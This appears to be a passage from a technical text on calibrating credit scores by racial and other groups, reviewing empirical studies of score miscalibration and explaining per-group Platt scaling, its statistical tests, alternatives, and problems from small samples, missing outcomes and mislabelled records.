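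Recent immigrants repay better than their credit scores suggest. The Federal Reserve attributes this to their short credit histories, which make their files look like those of young people, who tend to repay poorly. A model that uses only the credit file cannot distinguish the two groups, so it gives them the same score.

The Federal Reserve also checked whether items in the credit file were acting as stand-ins for race. Staff built their own scoring model, then refitted it on members of only one racial group. The scores hardly changed, so the items seem to separate good borrowers from bad in much the same way whatever the sample's race. The model's weights were not the source of the difference between groups. Groups still repaid at different rates at the same score, and a separate curve for each group can capture that difference.

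*Classification* replots these data and reaches a milder conclusion. It uses the 174,047 people with a known race, score and outcome, of whom 133,165 were white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. It plots the share of each group without a serious delinquency at each score and finds the curves "reasonably well aligned". It concludes that relabelling the scores would make them roughly calibrated by group. The two accounts are compatible, because the chapter judges the curves by eye and gives no figure for the distance between them. A gap of ten percentage points takes up only a tenth of the height of a chart that runs from 0 to 100 percent, but it would be expensive for a lender who sets interest rates from the score.

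Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) give figures from much better data in *Credit Access in the United States*. They linked credit bureau files to census and tax records for over 25 million people, so they knew each person's self-reported race and, for those born between 1978 and 1985, their parents' income. They took 2016 scores from VantageScore 4.0, a competitor of FICO that runs from 300 to 850, and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on an account by 2020. The results below are for people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650.

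| Background | Seriously delinquent within four years |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth of incomes | 54% |
| Parents in the top fifth of incomes | 43% |
| Parents without a high school degree | 53% |
| A parent with a bachelor's degree | 43% |
| Grew up in a county in the bottom fifth for repayment | 55% |
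| Grew up in a county in the top fifth for repayment | 43% |

Thirty-nine percent of Black borrowers and 53 percent of white borrowers with a score of 650 avoided serious delinquency. The score violates sufficiency for every trait in the table, and in each case it overstates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness. The racial gap persists among people with no late payments on file in 2016 and is larger there in relative terms.

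The gaps are widest among the young. Black 25-year-olds were on average 23 percent more likely to become delinquent than white 25-year-olds with the same score. The difference narrows by age 30, because the file by then contains more of each person's own missed payments. The remaining gap stays about the same for the rest of life. The theory predicts this pattern if a young person's file contains too little information to make their group irrelevant to predicting delinquency.

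A different scoring formula would probably not reduce the gaps. Bakker and colleagues made their own predictions of delinquency from the credit files and found broadly similar patterns, so they attribute the gaps to the information in credit reports rather than to VantageScore's method. VantageScore's researchers had reported no racial bias in the same score, but they inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues show that this is the main reason the findings differ.

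### What else could explain the gap

Lenders might create the difference themselves by charging Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same score, who may then fall behind less often because their loans are cheaper. The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher rates on car and instalment loans at a given score. Bakker and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the delinquencies that produce the gaps in early adulthood are mostly unpaid phone, electricity and other household bills, on which everyone gets much the same terms. This is a good argument for young adults, but a weaker one for people in their late thirties with car loans and mortgages.

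One weakness in the evidence is that Bakker and colleagues count a serious delinquency on any account, while a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a particular new loan. Someone who ignores a phone bill may still pay the mortgage every month. The gap at a score of 650 could therefore be larger or smaller for a given type of loan.

Findings for mortgages conflict. Bakker and colleagues cite two studies in which Black borrowers had higher mortgage delinquency rates than white borrowers with similar credit scores, but also note that Blattner and Nelson (2024) found no evidence of calibration bias among mortgage applicants. Both results could be right if mortgage lenders also screen applicants on factors such as income and savings, and this screening removes the difference among the people studied. Calibration depends on the population as well as the score, so a score that is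 miscalibrated among all Americans with a credit file can still be calibrated among one bank's customers.

A calibration test misses a problem with short credit histories. According to Bakker and colleagues, Blattner and Nelson show that these histories group minority borrowers who have solid repayment records with riskier people.

### The opposite bias among people who repay

The figures at a score of 650 suggest that credit scores favour Black borrowers. When Bakker and colleagues compare people with the same later repayment instead of the same score, the scores appear to disfavour Black borrowers. They call this kind of difference balance bias. It concerns separation, whereas the earlier test concerned sufficiency.

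Among people who had no serious delinquency between 2016 and 2020, the average score in 2016 was 735 for white borrowers. The average was 75 points lower for Black borrowers, 36 points lower for Hispanic borrowers and 17 points higher for Asian borrowers. People from the poorest fifth of families scored 41 points below those from the richest fifth. Among people who did become delinquent, Black borrowers scored 39 points below white borrowers.

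A Black borrower who goes on to repay in full has probably paid more for credit than a white borrower who does the same, because the Black borrower's score was lower. Yet a Black borrower with a score of 650 is a worse risk than a white borrower with the same score. These can both be true because the score is imperfect. Someone who will repay can have a credit file that resembles those of people who won't, and such files are more common in a group with more delinquencies.

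Correcting the first bias makes the second one worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score included the predictive information in race, the average gap between Black and white borrowers would grow from 100 points to about 130. Black borrowers who repay would then score even further below white borrowers who repay. Descriptions of per-group calibration as a remedy for racial bias should specify which bias, since calibrating American credit scores this way would lower Black applicants' scores.

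### Prices set from a miscalibrated model

Credit files show whether borrowers fell behind on payments, but not how much a lender earned from them. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online lending platform made in 2019. Software determined every approval and interest rate without using race or sex.

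Coots and colleagues compared profit because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender judges every applicant's risk perfectly. Suppose such a lender approves everyone whose risk is below 10 percent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2 percent and most in another have a risk of 8 percent, the second group will default more often. But if the interest rate matches each borrower's risk, loans to both groups should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn less has received better terms than its risk justified. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the sum lent.

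Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent, against 8.3 percent for men. By this measure the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women.

The platform set higher target returns for Black borrowers and men but earned less from them. These were also among the groups on which the lender lost the largest share of its money, so a willingness to accept lower returns from safer customers cannot explain the gaps in returns. Shopping around does not seem to explain them either. Coots and colleagues estimated what the loans would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

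The platform withheld its risk score but shared the data that went into it, so Coots and colleagues tested for miscalibration by training two models of their own on the same loans. The blind model used the platform's data without race or sex, and the aware model added both. On loans held back from training, the blind model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The aware model was calibrated for all of these groups. They then estimated how approvals and interest rates would change if the platform switched from the blind model to the aware one.

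| Group | Annual return on loans | Default risk in the blind model | Change in approval rate with the aware model | Change in average interest rate with the aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic, Asian | 8.3–8.8% | About right | About +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

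The blind model is only a reconstruction of the platform's real score, which might behave differently. Coots and colleagues therefore also compared borrowers who had been given the same interest rate, which should rise with the platform's own estimate of risk. At a given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. This supports the reconstruction without requiring access to the real score. The size of the errors is harder to determine, because the paper presents calibration only as curves and the platform inferred race and sex from names and addresses.

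The comparison between the models with and without race and sex is still the closest thing to an experiment on this question. The lender's dataset was large and unusually rich, with non-traditional information that credit bureaus do not have. Even so, the model without race and sex produced a miscalibrated score, and adding them removed the miscalibration. Fair lending law does not allow a platform to use the model that includes them.

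### When a correction has something to correct

A lender can check whether its scores are calibrated by group by plotting a calibration curve for each group from its own loans. If the curves coincide but lie off the diagonal, as they might after oversampling bad accounts, one Platt curve for all borrowers is enough. Separate Platt curves are worth fitting only if the groups' repayment rates differ at the same score.

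A score that uses the group, or data that easily predict it, may already be calibrated by group. A gap is much more likely if the score leaves out a trait that helps predict repayment even after accounting for everything else in the file. The evidence so far suggests that this is true of race in American credit scores, particularly for young adults. It is probably also true of sex in some markets, as Coots and colleagues cite another study in which credit scores overestimated the default risk of women among subprime borrowers. Lenders should not assume that their own gap is the same size as the one in national data, though, because mortgage applicants behaved so differently.

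A single curve can look accurate overall while being much less accurate for a minority. Suppose 1,000 white and 200 Black applicants have a score of 650 and avoid delinquency at the rates Bakker and colleagues found, 53 and 39 percent. In total, 608 of the 1,200 avoid delinquency, so a well-fitted common curve gives everyone with that score a probability of about 51 percent. That is about two percentage points too low for the white applicants and twelve too high for the Black applicants. Separate curves would raise the white applicants' predictions slightly and lower the Black applicants' by nearly a quarter.

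## Fitting Platt scaling separately for each group

If borrowers with the same score repay at different rates in different groups, the lender has to estimate a separate repayment curve for each group, written r_a(s) in the proof above. Measuring the repayment rate at every score value would take a very large number of loans. Platt scaling needs far fewer because it assumes the curve is S-shaped and fully described by two numbers, one for its position and one for its steepness. Platt (1999) devised the method for support vector machines, classifiers that output a distance from a boundary instead of a probability, but it works on any numerical score.

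### The procedure in order

1. Take past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows and whom the model did not see in training, and score them.
2. Sort them by sensitive group.
3. In each group a, find the α and β that make the curve P(Y = 1 | s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βs))) fit the outcomes best, meaning with the lowest log-loss.
4. Score each new applicant as usual, then pass the score through the curve of the applicant's own group.
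5. Check calibration in each group on a third set of borrowers, whom neither the model nor the curves have seen.

Log-loss is the sum, over borrowers, of −log p for those who repay and −log(1 − p) for those who default, where p is the predicted probability of repaying and log is the natural logarithm. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the borrower repays and 2.30 if the borrower defaults, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

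The first step matters because a flexible model partly memorises its training data. A score of 0.95 may correspond to an actual rate of 95 percent among the borrowers it trained on, but only 88 percent among new applicants. A curve fitted to the training borrowers would not correct for this difference. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses half the data for training and a quarter each for calibration and evaluation, but fits a Platt curve for each outcome instead of each group. Holding borrowers back leaves fewer for the model to learn from.

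The fifth step also needs its own data. If the lender converts the corrected scores to log-odds and repeats step 3 on the borrowers used to fit the curves, it will always get α = 0 and β = 1 in every group, however bad the curves are, because the original fit already chose the best intercept and slope for those borrowers. Values near 0 and 1 are evidence of good calibration only when they come from borrowers not used in the fit. A slope clearly below 1 on this new data means the corrected scores are still too extreme.

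### Platt's notation and the version for credit scores

Platt wrote the curve as 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), where f is the classifier's output, A = −β and B = −α, so a useful score has a negative A. Kozodoi and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + exp(a(S + b))), where a = −β and b = α/β. A group with α = −0.4 and β = 0.8 has A = −0.8 and B = 0.4 in Platt's notation, and a = −0.8 and b = −0.5 in theirs.

The three forms give the same curves except when the score has no predictive value within a group. The right curve is then flat at the group's base rate, which the form with α and β produces when β is zero. In the form a(S + b), setting a to zero gives everyone in the group a probability of exactly 50 percent. Software that fits α and β avoids this problem.

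Platt also did not fit the curve to plain ones and zeros. As Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, set out, he replaced the outcomes with slightly softer targets. In a group with N₊ repayers and N₋ defaulters, these are

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a repayer and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a defaulter.

To see why, suppose a group has 18 repayers and 2 defaulters, and the defaulters have the two lowest scores. The plain log-loss keeps falling as the curve gets steeper, so no finite β minimises it, and the fit approaches a vertical step that predicts 0 for the defaulters and 1 for the repayers. With Platt's targets, which are 0.95 and 0.25 here, predicting exactly 0 or 1 would give an infinite loss. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem with these softened targets always has a finite solution and is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum.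 They also correct a bug in Platt's published code.

The softening introduces a small error. In the group of 20, the predictions add up to 17.6 repayers instead of 18, or 88 percent instead of 90. In general, the total is off by N₊/(N₊ + 2) − N₋/(N₋ + 2), which is always less than one borrower. A lender with thousands of loans in each group can skip the softening and use ordinary logistic regression. The formula in Kozodoi and colleagues uses the unsoftened outcomes.

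### Raw score or log-odds

The lender must also decide what to use as s. A support vector machine's output can be any number, but many credit models already return a probability between 0 and 1. The lender can put that probability p straight into the curve or first convert it to log-odds.

It matters whether Platt scaling takes a probability or its log-odds as input. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beyond sigmoids* that when the input is a probability, no values of α and β leave it unchanged. Platt scaling can then spoil a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have scores of 0.79, 0.89 and 0.99, and each score is the true probability of repayment. The best-fitting curve turns these scores into about 0.775, 0.92 and 0.975. The safest borrowers' predicted default risk rises from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, which would be a serious mistake if the lender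 used it to set the price of a loan. With log-odds as the input, α = 0 and β = 1 leave every score unchanged.

Log-odds also suit the errors that credit models make. In the earlier example, where oversampling bad accounts divided everyone's odds by 19, the correction is α = log 19, or about 2.94, with β = 1. Kull and colleagues describe another error, in which a model treats several copies of one piece of evidence as independent. If a model counts the same information three times, true odds of 4 to 1 become 64 to 1, and an 80 percent chance of repaying appears as 98.5 percent. The correction is α = 0 and β = 1/3. Platt scaling removes both errors completely when applied to log-odds, but neither when applied to probabilities.

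*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in nearly 2,000 experiments, each of which recalibrated one model's predictions on one data set. Across the three groups of experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, the log-odds version ranked among the three best methods. The probability version gave worse predictions than no recalibration on the largest set of tabular data, the kind lenders use. It is also the version in scikit-learn, a popular software library, so a lender who uses that implementation should check what goes into it. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) also converts probabilities to log-odds first, on the grounds that Platt's curve was meant for an unbounded input.

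A score in points usually needs no conversion. If every 20 points double the odds, the points are a linear function of the log-odds, and β accounts for the change of units.

### What the fit guarantees on its own data

The best α and β satisfy two equations. Write z = α + βs for one borrower. The derivative of that borrower's log-loss with respect to z is p − y, the prediction minus the outcome. Raising α by one unit raises z by one unit, and raising β by one unit raises z by s. At the minimum neither change can help, so within each group

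Σ(p − y) = 0 and Σ s(p − y) = 0,

where the sums run over the group's borrowers in the fitting data. (With Platt's softened targets, the target takes the place of y.)

Dividing the first equation by the number of borrowers in a group shows that the group's average prediction equals the share who repaid. A single curve for everyone does not guarantee this for each group. The two equations together imply that the error has no linear correlation with the score within a group, so the predictions can't go steadily from too low at poor scores to too high at good ones.

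The fitted probabilities can still be wrong for scores in the middle of the range. Suppose a group has 1,000 borrowers at each of three raw scores, measured in log-odds, and the best fit is α = 0 and β = 1.

| Raw log-odds | Predicted repayers | Actual repayers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 520 |
| 1 | 731 | 691 |
| 2 | 881 | 901 |
| Total | 2,112 | 2,112 |

The errors are −20, +40 and −20, which sum to zero, so the totals match. Multiplying each error by its score and adding gives 0 + 40 − 40 = 0, so the second equation also holds. Yet the lender overestimates the middle borrowers' repayment rate by four percentage points. More loan data would not fix this, because no S-shaped curve passes through all three actual rates.

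Full calibration requires the group's true repayment curve to be logistic in s. (The only exception is a flat fit, which is trivially calibrated because it gives everyone in the group the base rate.) Kull and colleagues show that the curve is exactly logistic when, for example, the scores of repayers and the scores of defaulters are normally distributed with equal variance. The slope β is then the difference between the two means divided by that variance. The base rate affects only α, to which it adds its log-odds.

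A group's β is small when the score separates its good and bad borrowers poorly, because their average scores are close together. A group that differs from the others only in its repayment rate has the same β but a different α.

*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) warns that Platt scaling depends strongly on its assumption about the distribution of scores. That is true, but the assumption only concerns the ratio of repayers to defaulters at each score. This ratio has to vary with the score as it would if repayers' scores and defaulters' scores each followed a bell curve, and quite different distributions can have the same ratio.

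### Two fits as one regression

Fitting two groups separately gives the same result as one logistic regression on all borrowers with extra terms for the group. Let b equal 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A:

log-odds of repaying = α + βs + δb + ηbs.

For group A the last two terms are zero, so the intercept is α and the slope is β. For group B the intercept is α + δ and the slope is β + η. The total log-loss is a sum over group A plus a sum over group B, and each group's intercept and slope can vary independently of the other's, so minimising the total gives the same result as fitting each group separately. The equivalence fails if the software penalises large weights, as some programs do by default, or if it computes Platt's softened targets from the pooled counts.

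Writing the fits this way allows a standard statistical test of sufficiency. If δ and η are both zero, both groups share one curve. If the true curves are logistic, the repayment rate at each score then does not depend on the group, which is sufficiency. Let D be the reduction in total log-loss from fitting two separate curves instead of a single common one. The test compares 2D with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. For two groups the p-value is exp(−D), so a reduction of 3 is significant at the 5 percent level. Each further group adds two more terms and two more degrees of freedom.

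The test resembles Cleary's regression test for college admissions, but it fits a logistic curve instead of a straight line and adds a term that lets the slopes differ between groups. Both tests can go wrong in the same two ways.

The test can pass a score that violates sufficiency. For example, a second group could have 480, 771 and 861 repayers at the same three scores as the group in the table above. Its best fit would also be α = 0 and β = 1, so δ and η would be zero and the test would detect no difference between the groups. But at the middle score, 69 percent of the first group repay, compared with 77 percent of the second. Neither the test nor the correction detects this eight-point gap, because both depend on the data only through the fitted logistic curve.

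The test can also reject a score that satisfies sufficiency if the groups share a curve that is not logistic, but their scores cover different parts of it. Plotting each group's actual repayment rates guards against both mistakes.

It is best to test the two terms together, because the size of δ depends on where the scale has its zero. On a scale of credit points, δ is the gap between groups at a score of zero, which no borrower has. Subtracting a typical score, such as 650, from everyone's points makes δ the gap at 650. With millions of borrowers, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point will be statistically significant, so a significant result does not mean the gap is large.

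### An example with two groups

Suppose a lender's model returns probabilities, and the fits on log-odds give α = 0 and β = 1 in group A and α = −0.4 and β = 0.8 in group B. The model was already calibrated for group A. In the single regression, δ is −0.4 and η is −0.2.

An applicant with a raw score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386. In group A the correction changes nothing. In group B the corrected log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 1.386 = 0.709, which converts back to a probability of 0.67. Other scores move by different amounts:

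| Raw score | Corrected in group A | Corrected in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The negative α lowers the odds for everyone in group B by a third, and the β below 1 pulls extreme scores towards 0.5. The two effects cancel at a raw score of about 0.12. Below that, the correction slightly raises group B's scores.

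Suppose the lender approves everyone with a corrected score of at least 0.75 (log-odds of at least 1.099). In group A, the raw cut-off is also 0.75. In group B, an applicant needs raw log-odds of at least (1.099 + 0.4)/0.8 = 1.873, or a raw score of about 0.87. A single cut-off on the corrected score is therefore equivalent to a different raw cut-off for each group. Group B applicants with raw scores between 0.75 and 0.87 are rejected under this policy but would be approved under a common raw cut-off of 0.75.

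Lenders who run several scorecards have long done something similar. A score of 620 is useful only if it means the same odds whichever scorecard produced it. To align them, the lender estimates how the log-odds of repaying depend on each scorecard's raw output, then converts the result to common points. On the scale used earlier, where 600 points mean odds of 19 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds, the conversion is

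points = 600 + (20/log 2) × (α + βs − log 19).

If the lender estimates α and β by logistic regression on each scorecard's past borrowers, this is per-group Platt scaling with the scorecard in place of the sensitive group. Converting the result to points only changes the units. In the example, a raw score of 0.80 converts to 555 points in group A and about 20 fewer in group B, because the odds in group B are roughly half as good. A lender could also fit a line to the odds observed in bands of scores, or use each model's log-odds unchanged. Both methods are meant to produce the same scale, but using the log-odds unchanged leaves any miscalibration in place.

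The credit file determines which scorecard applies, so two people with identical files get identical points. Aligned scorecards can therefore each be calibrated and still leave the gaps between racial groups that Bakker and colleagues measured.

### What the correction does to rankings

As long as β is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score within the group. Every cut-off on the corrected score therefore picks out the same people as some cut-off on the raw score. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off, so the group's ROC curve and AUC stay the same. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes the same property of all strictly increasing corrections. A negative β reverses the group's ranking, which is a sign that the score does not work for that group or that there are too few borrowers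 to tell.

Fitting each group separately changes rankings across groups. In the example, an applicant from group B with a raw score of 0.80 ranks above one from group A with 0.70 before the correction. Afterwards their scores are 0.67 and 0.70, so the order is reversed. If the fitted curves are exactly right, these swaps cannot lower the AUC over all applicants, because ordering people by P(Y = 1 | S, A) gives the best ranking possible from the score and group together. If the curves have the wrong shape, the swaps may lower the AUC.

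Per-group Platt scaling can't make up for a score that carries little information about a group's members, as with the short credit histories discussed earlier. Berta and colleagues split prediction error into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the score separates good cases from bad ones. No function of the score alone can reduce refinement error. A strictly increasing function leaves it unchanged, and one that merges different scores can increase it. Per-group Platt scaling also uses group membership, so it can improve predictions over the whole population. But membership is the same for everyone within a group, so the method can't reduce refinement error there.

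The correction can even make the weakness more visible. With β = 0.8, an applicant from group B needs a raw score of 0.96 to reach a corrected score of 0.90, and a model with little information on a group rarely produces scores that high.

### Other curves a lender could fit

Kozodoi and colleagues list histogram binning and isotonic regression, applied group by group, as alternatives to Platt scaling that also aim for sufficiency. Kull and colleagues' beta calibration could be used in the same way.

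Histogram binning sorts a group's scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of borrowers in its bin who repaid. It assumes nothing about the shape of the curve relating scores to repayment rates. But everyone in a bin gets the same corrected score, and a bin with few borrowers gives an unreliable rate. In a small group, a higher-scoring bin can easily have a lower rate than the bin below it.

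Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never falls. Where repayment rates rise with the score, the fitted values match them. Where a rate drops below the previous one, the method pools neighbouring sets of borrowers and assigns them their combined repayment rate. If four equally large sets of borrowers, in order of score, repay at 70, 80, 76 and 90 percent, the fitted values are 70, 78, 78 and 90 percent. The method never reverses the order of borrowers, but it creates ties. A lender whose cut-off falls on a tie has to accept or reject all the tied borrowers.

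Beta calibration keeps a formula but adds a parameter:

log-odds of repaying = a log p − b log(1 − p) + c.

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling on log-odds. Letting them differ allows the curve to bend differently for low and high scores. This extra freedom helps little for a lender whose applicants nearly all score above 0.9, because log p varies only between about −0.1 and 0, so a has little effect on the shape of the curve.

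| Method | Curve in each group | Order within the group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | S-shaped, two parameters | Kept if β is positive | Wrong if the true curve has another shape |
| Beta calibration | Three parameters, includes Platt scaling on log-odds | Kept | Still a fixed family of shapes |
| Histogram binning | One rate per bin | Ties, and possible reversals between bins | Unreliable in thinly filled bins |
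| Isotonic regression | Steps that never fall | Ties | Overfits small samples |

On the fitting data, each rate predicted by either step method equals the actual rate among the borrowers who receive it, which is much more than the two equations of Platt scaling guarantee. This is a poor reason to prefer the step methods, because Berta and colleagues found that binning methods did well on calibration error measured in bins but often gave a worse Brier score on new data than no correction. They therefore rank methods by how much the Brier score improves.

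Their results support smooth curves with few parameters, though less strongly for credit than the overall ranking suggests. With yes-or-no outcomes, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds the square of the log-odds to Platt's formula. Platt scaling ranked this high partly because it came first across 13 experiments on images. On both collections of tabular data, it ranked below beta calibration, quadratic scaling and splines, which are smooth, flexible curves. In the larger collection, 832 experiments with established models such as logistic regression and boosted trees, no method consistently improved on the unadjusted scores.

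Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, report less favourable results for Platt scaling. They tested 21 kinds of model on tabular tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. Platt scaling lowered log-loss in 49.8 percent of cases, against 67.1 percent for beta calibration. It still cut log-loss by almost 10 percent on average, because the improvements were larger than the setbacks. The setbacks occurred mainly with strong models. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, and generally harmed CatBoost, a modern method based on decision trees. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that part of the harm may come from holding back data for calibration, which left the corrected models with less to train on.

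Both benchmarks fitted a single curve to everyone, so they don't directly test the per-group method. They also share some data sets, so they aren't independent of each other. Their warning about good models still applies, because correcting a score that is already close to calibrated in a group can improve it only a little and can easily add error. Splitting the data also leaves fewer borrowers for fitting each curve, which favours methods with two or three parameters over step functions.

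A lender can check whether the logistic shape fits by adding the squared log-odds to each group's regression, as quadratic scaling does. If the squared term's coefficient is close to zero, Platt's curve is probably adequate for that group. If it is clearly different from zero, the spread of scores may differ between repayers and defaulters, which is the case quadratic scaling was designed for. The lender should then check the fitted curve before using it, because a quadratic eventually reverses direction and could give borrowers with the highest scores a lower estimated chance of repaying than those just below them.

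## Small groups, missing outcomes and guessed group membership

The α and β that a lender fits for a group depend on which borrowers happen to be in its records. In a small group, chance alone can make a separate curve less accurate than one fitted to all borrowers. Loan records also lack outcomes for refused applicants and, in the United States, usually lack race, and adding more records of the same kind does not fill these gaps.

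### How many defaults a group needs

Suppose each of n borrowers in a group repays with probability p. The observed share of repayers then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the variance of the log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)). The standard error is its square root:

1/√(np(1 − p)).

With 400 borrowers and a default rate of 8 percent, np(1 − p) is 29.4 and the standard error of the log-odds is 0.184. The log-odds of default are −2.44, so the 95 percent range is −2.44 ± 0.36, which corresponds to a default rate between about 5.7 and 11.1 percent. When defaults are rare, np(1 − p) is close to the number of defaults, here 32. A group of 3,200 borrowers with 32 defaults would have almost the same standard error.

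This is roughly the error in α if the lender measures scores from the group's average. The error in β is the same figure divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, with each borrower weighted by p(1 − p). If that standard deviation is 1 on the log-odds scale, a true β of 1 could easily come out as 0.65 or 1.35. The two errors combine for borrowers far from the average. Two units away, the standard error of the corrected log-odds is about 0.4, as large as the −0.4 shift in the earlier two-group example.

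A lender can reduce this noise by pulling the group's estimate towards the pooled fit, which statisticians call shrinkage. Let σ be the standard error of the group's α and τ the typical size of true differences between a group and the pool. If the lender keeps a fraction w of the estimated difference, the expected squared error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ².

The first term is noise, and the second is the part of the true difference that the lender discards. The sum is smallest at w = τ²/(τ² + σ²). With σ = 0.184 and τ = 0.2, w is 0.54, so an estimated difference of −0.4 becomes −0.22. The typical error is then 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a separate fit and 0.20 for the pooled curve. With ten times as many borrowers, w rises to 0.92, so the lender keeps 92% of the estimated difference.

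In the single regression with group terms, a penalty on δ² and η² has much the same effect. It pulls group B's fit towards group A's, which is close to the pooled fit if A is much larger. The lender can't estimate τ well from only two groups, so it has to choose the strength of the penalty by testing it on held-back borrowers. Shrinkage is also less fair to small groups. If a group's true difference is −0.4, the shrunken estimate leaves on average 0.18 of it uncorrected when the group is small, while a large group gets almost the full correction.

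Small samples also make calibration error look larger than it is. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and the lender sorts the 400 borrowers into ten bins of 40. If the true default rate is 8 percent, the usual measure of error, the average absolute gap between predicted and observed rates across bins, would be about 3.4 percentage points by chance alone. For a group of 40,000 it would be about 0.3 points, so the smaller group would look ten times worse calibrated. One remedy is to simulate outcomes from the predictions many times to see how large a gap a perfectly calibrated score would produce in a group of that size.

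### Repayment records cover only approved applicants

If a lender approves strictly by score, missing outcomes cause limited error. Everyone above the cut-off got a loan, so the repayment rate observed at each of those scores applies to all applicants with that score. The lender has no outcomes below the cut-off, so using the Platt curve there assumes that the same curve still holds. A group that faced a higher cut-off also has a narrower range of scores with known outcomes, and halving the spread of those scores doubles the error in the estimate of β.

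The harm is greater if past approvals used information that the score leaves out. For example, at one score, half the applicants in each group might have secure jobs and repay at 90 percent, while the other half repay at 70 percent. Suppose loan officers approved everyone with that score in group A but only those with secure jobs in group B. The recorded repayment rates would be 80 percent in A and 90 percent in B, although the applicants are equally good risks. The curve for group B would then be too high by 0.81 in log-odds at that score. If officers are strictest with low-scoring applicants and approve nearly everyone with a high score, the distortion is largest at low scores, so β is also too small.

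The group that lenders treated more harshly therefore looks safer than it is. A calibration check on held-out borrowers cannot reveal the error, because officers selected those borrowers too. The 90 percent figure holds as long as officers keep selecting borrowers the same way, but if the lender replaces their judgement with the corrected score, group B's new borrowers at that score will repay at 80 percent.

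Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which assigns outcomes to refused applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) uses a version called self-learning, in which a model trained on approved borrowers labels refused ones and then learns from its own labels. It beat earlier strategies on a real credit data set. But the labels add no information about repayment beyond what the approved borrowers' records contain. In the example, the model would predict that group B's refused applicants repay at 90 percent, when the true rate is 70 percent. Refitting with these labels would leave the curve unchanged but make it look more certain, because the sample would appear twice as large.

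Kozodoi is more cautious about the method in a later paper, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). The paper concludes that reject inference has modest potential to improve a scorecard and that correcting the scorecard's evaluation is much more promising. Using a corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 percent.

Another approach gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones. It works only if the lender recorded everything that influenced approval and every kind of applicant had some chance of getting a loan. In the example, nobody in group B without a secure job had any chance, so no weighting can help.

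The most reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. To measure a repayment rate of 70 percent to within five points either way, a lender needs about 320 such loans, of which about 96 would default. If each default costs $6,000, as with the $10,000 loan in the first section, the lender would lose about $576,000 before counting interest on the repaid loans. It would have to repeat the experiment for each group and each range of scores it wants to learn about.

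Selection also affects the evidence on real lenders. Coots and colleagues trained their models on funded loans from 2019, but their second data set covers 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 and includes refused applicants. Their estimate that approvals of Black applicants would fall by three points therefore assumes that the model still holds some years later and for people the platform turned down.

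### Outcomes recorded wrongly for one group

A lender can also observe an outcome and get it wrong, for instance by posting a payment to the wrong account. If such errors are more common in one group, calibration on the records produces miscalibration in reality. Let r be the true repayment rate at some score, f the share of repayers whom the lender records as defaulters, and e the share of defaulters whom it records as repayers. Then

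recorded rate = (1 − f)r + e(1 − r).

Suppose the records wrongly list 10 percent of group B's repaying borrowers as defaulters but are otherwise correct. If the records show that 81 percent of each group repaid at some score, the score passes a test of sufficiency. But the true repayment rate is 81 percent in group A and 90 percent in group B. Per-group Platt scaling would fit to the recorded 81 percent and underestimate how likely group B's borrowers are to repay.

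The fitted slope β is also far too small, because group B's recorded repayment rate can never exceed 90 percent. True rates of 50 and 99 percent become recorded rates of 45 and 89 percent, which halves the distance between them in log-odds. As a result, the model understates repayment probability most for the safest borrowers in group B.

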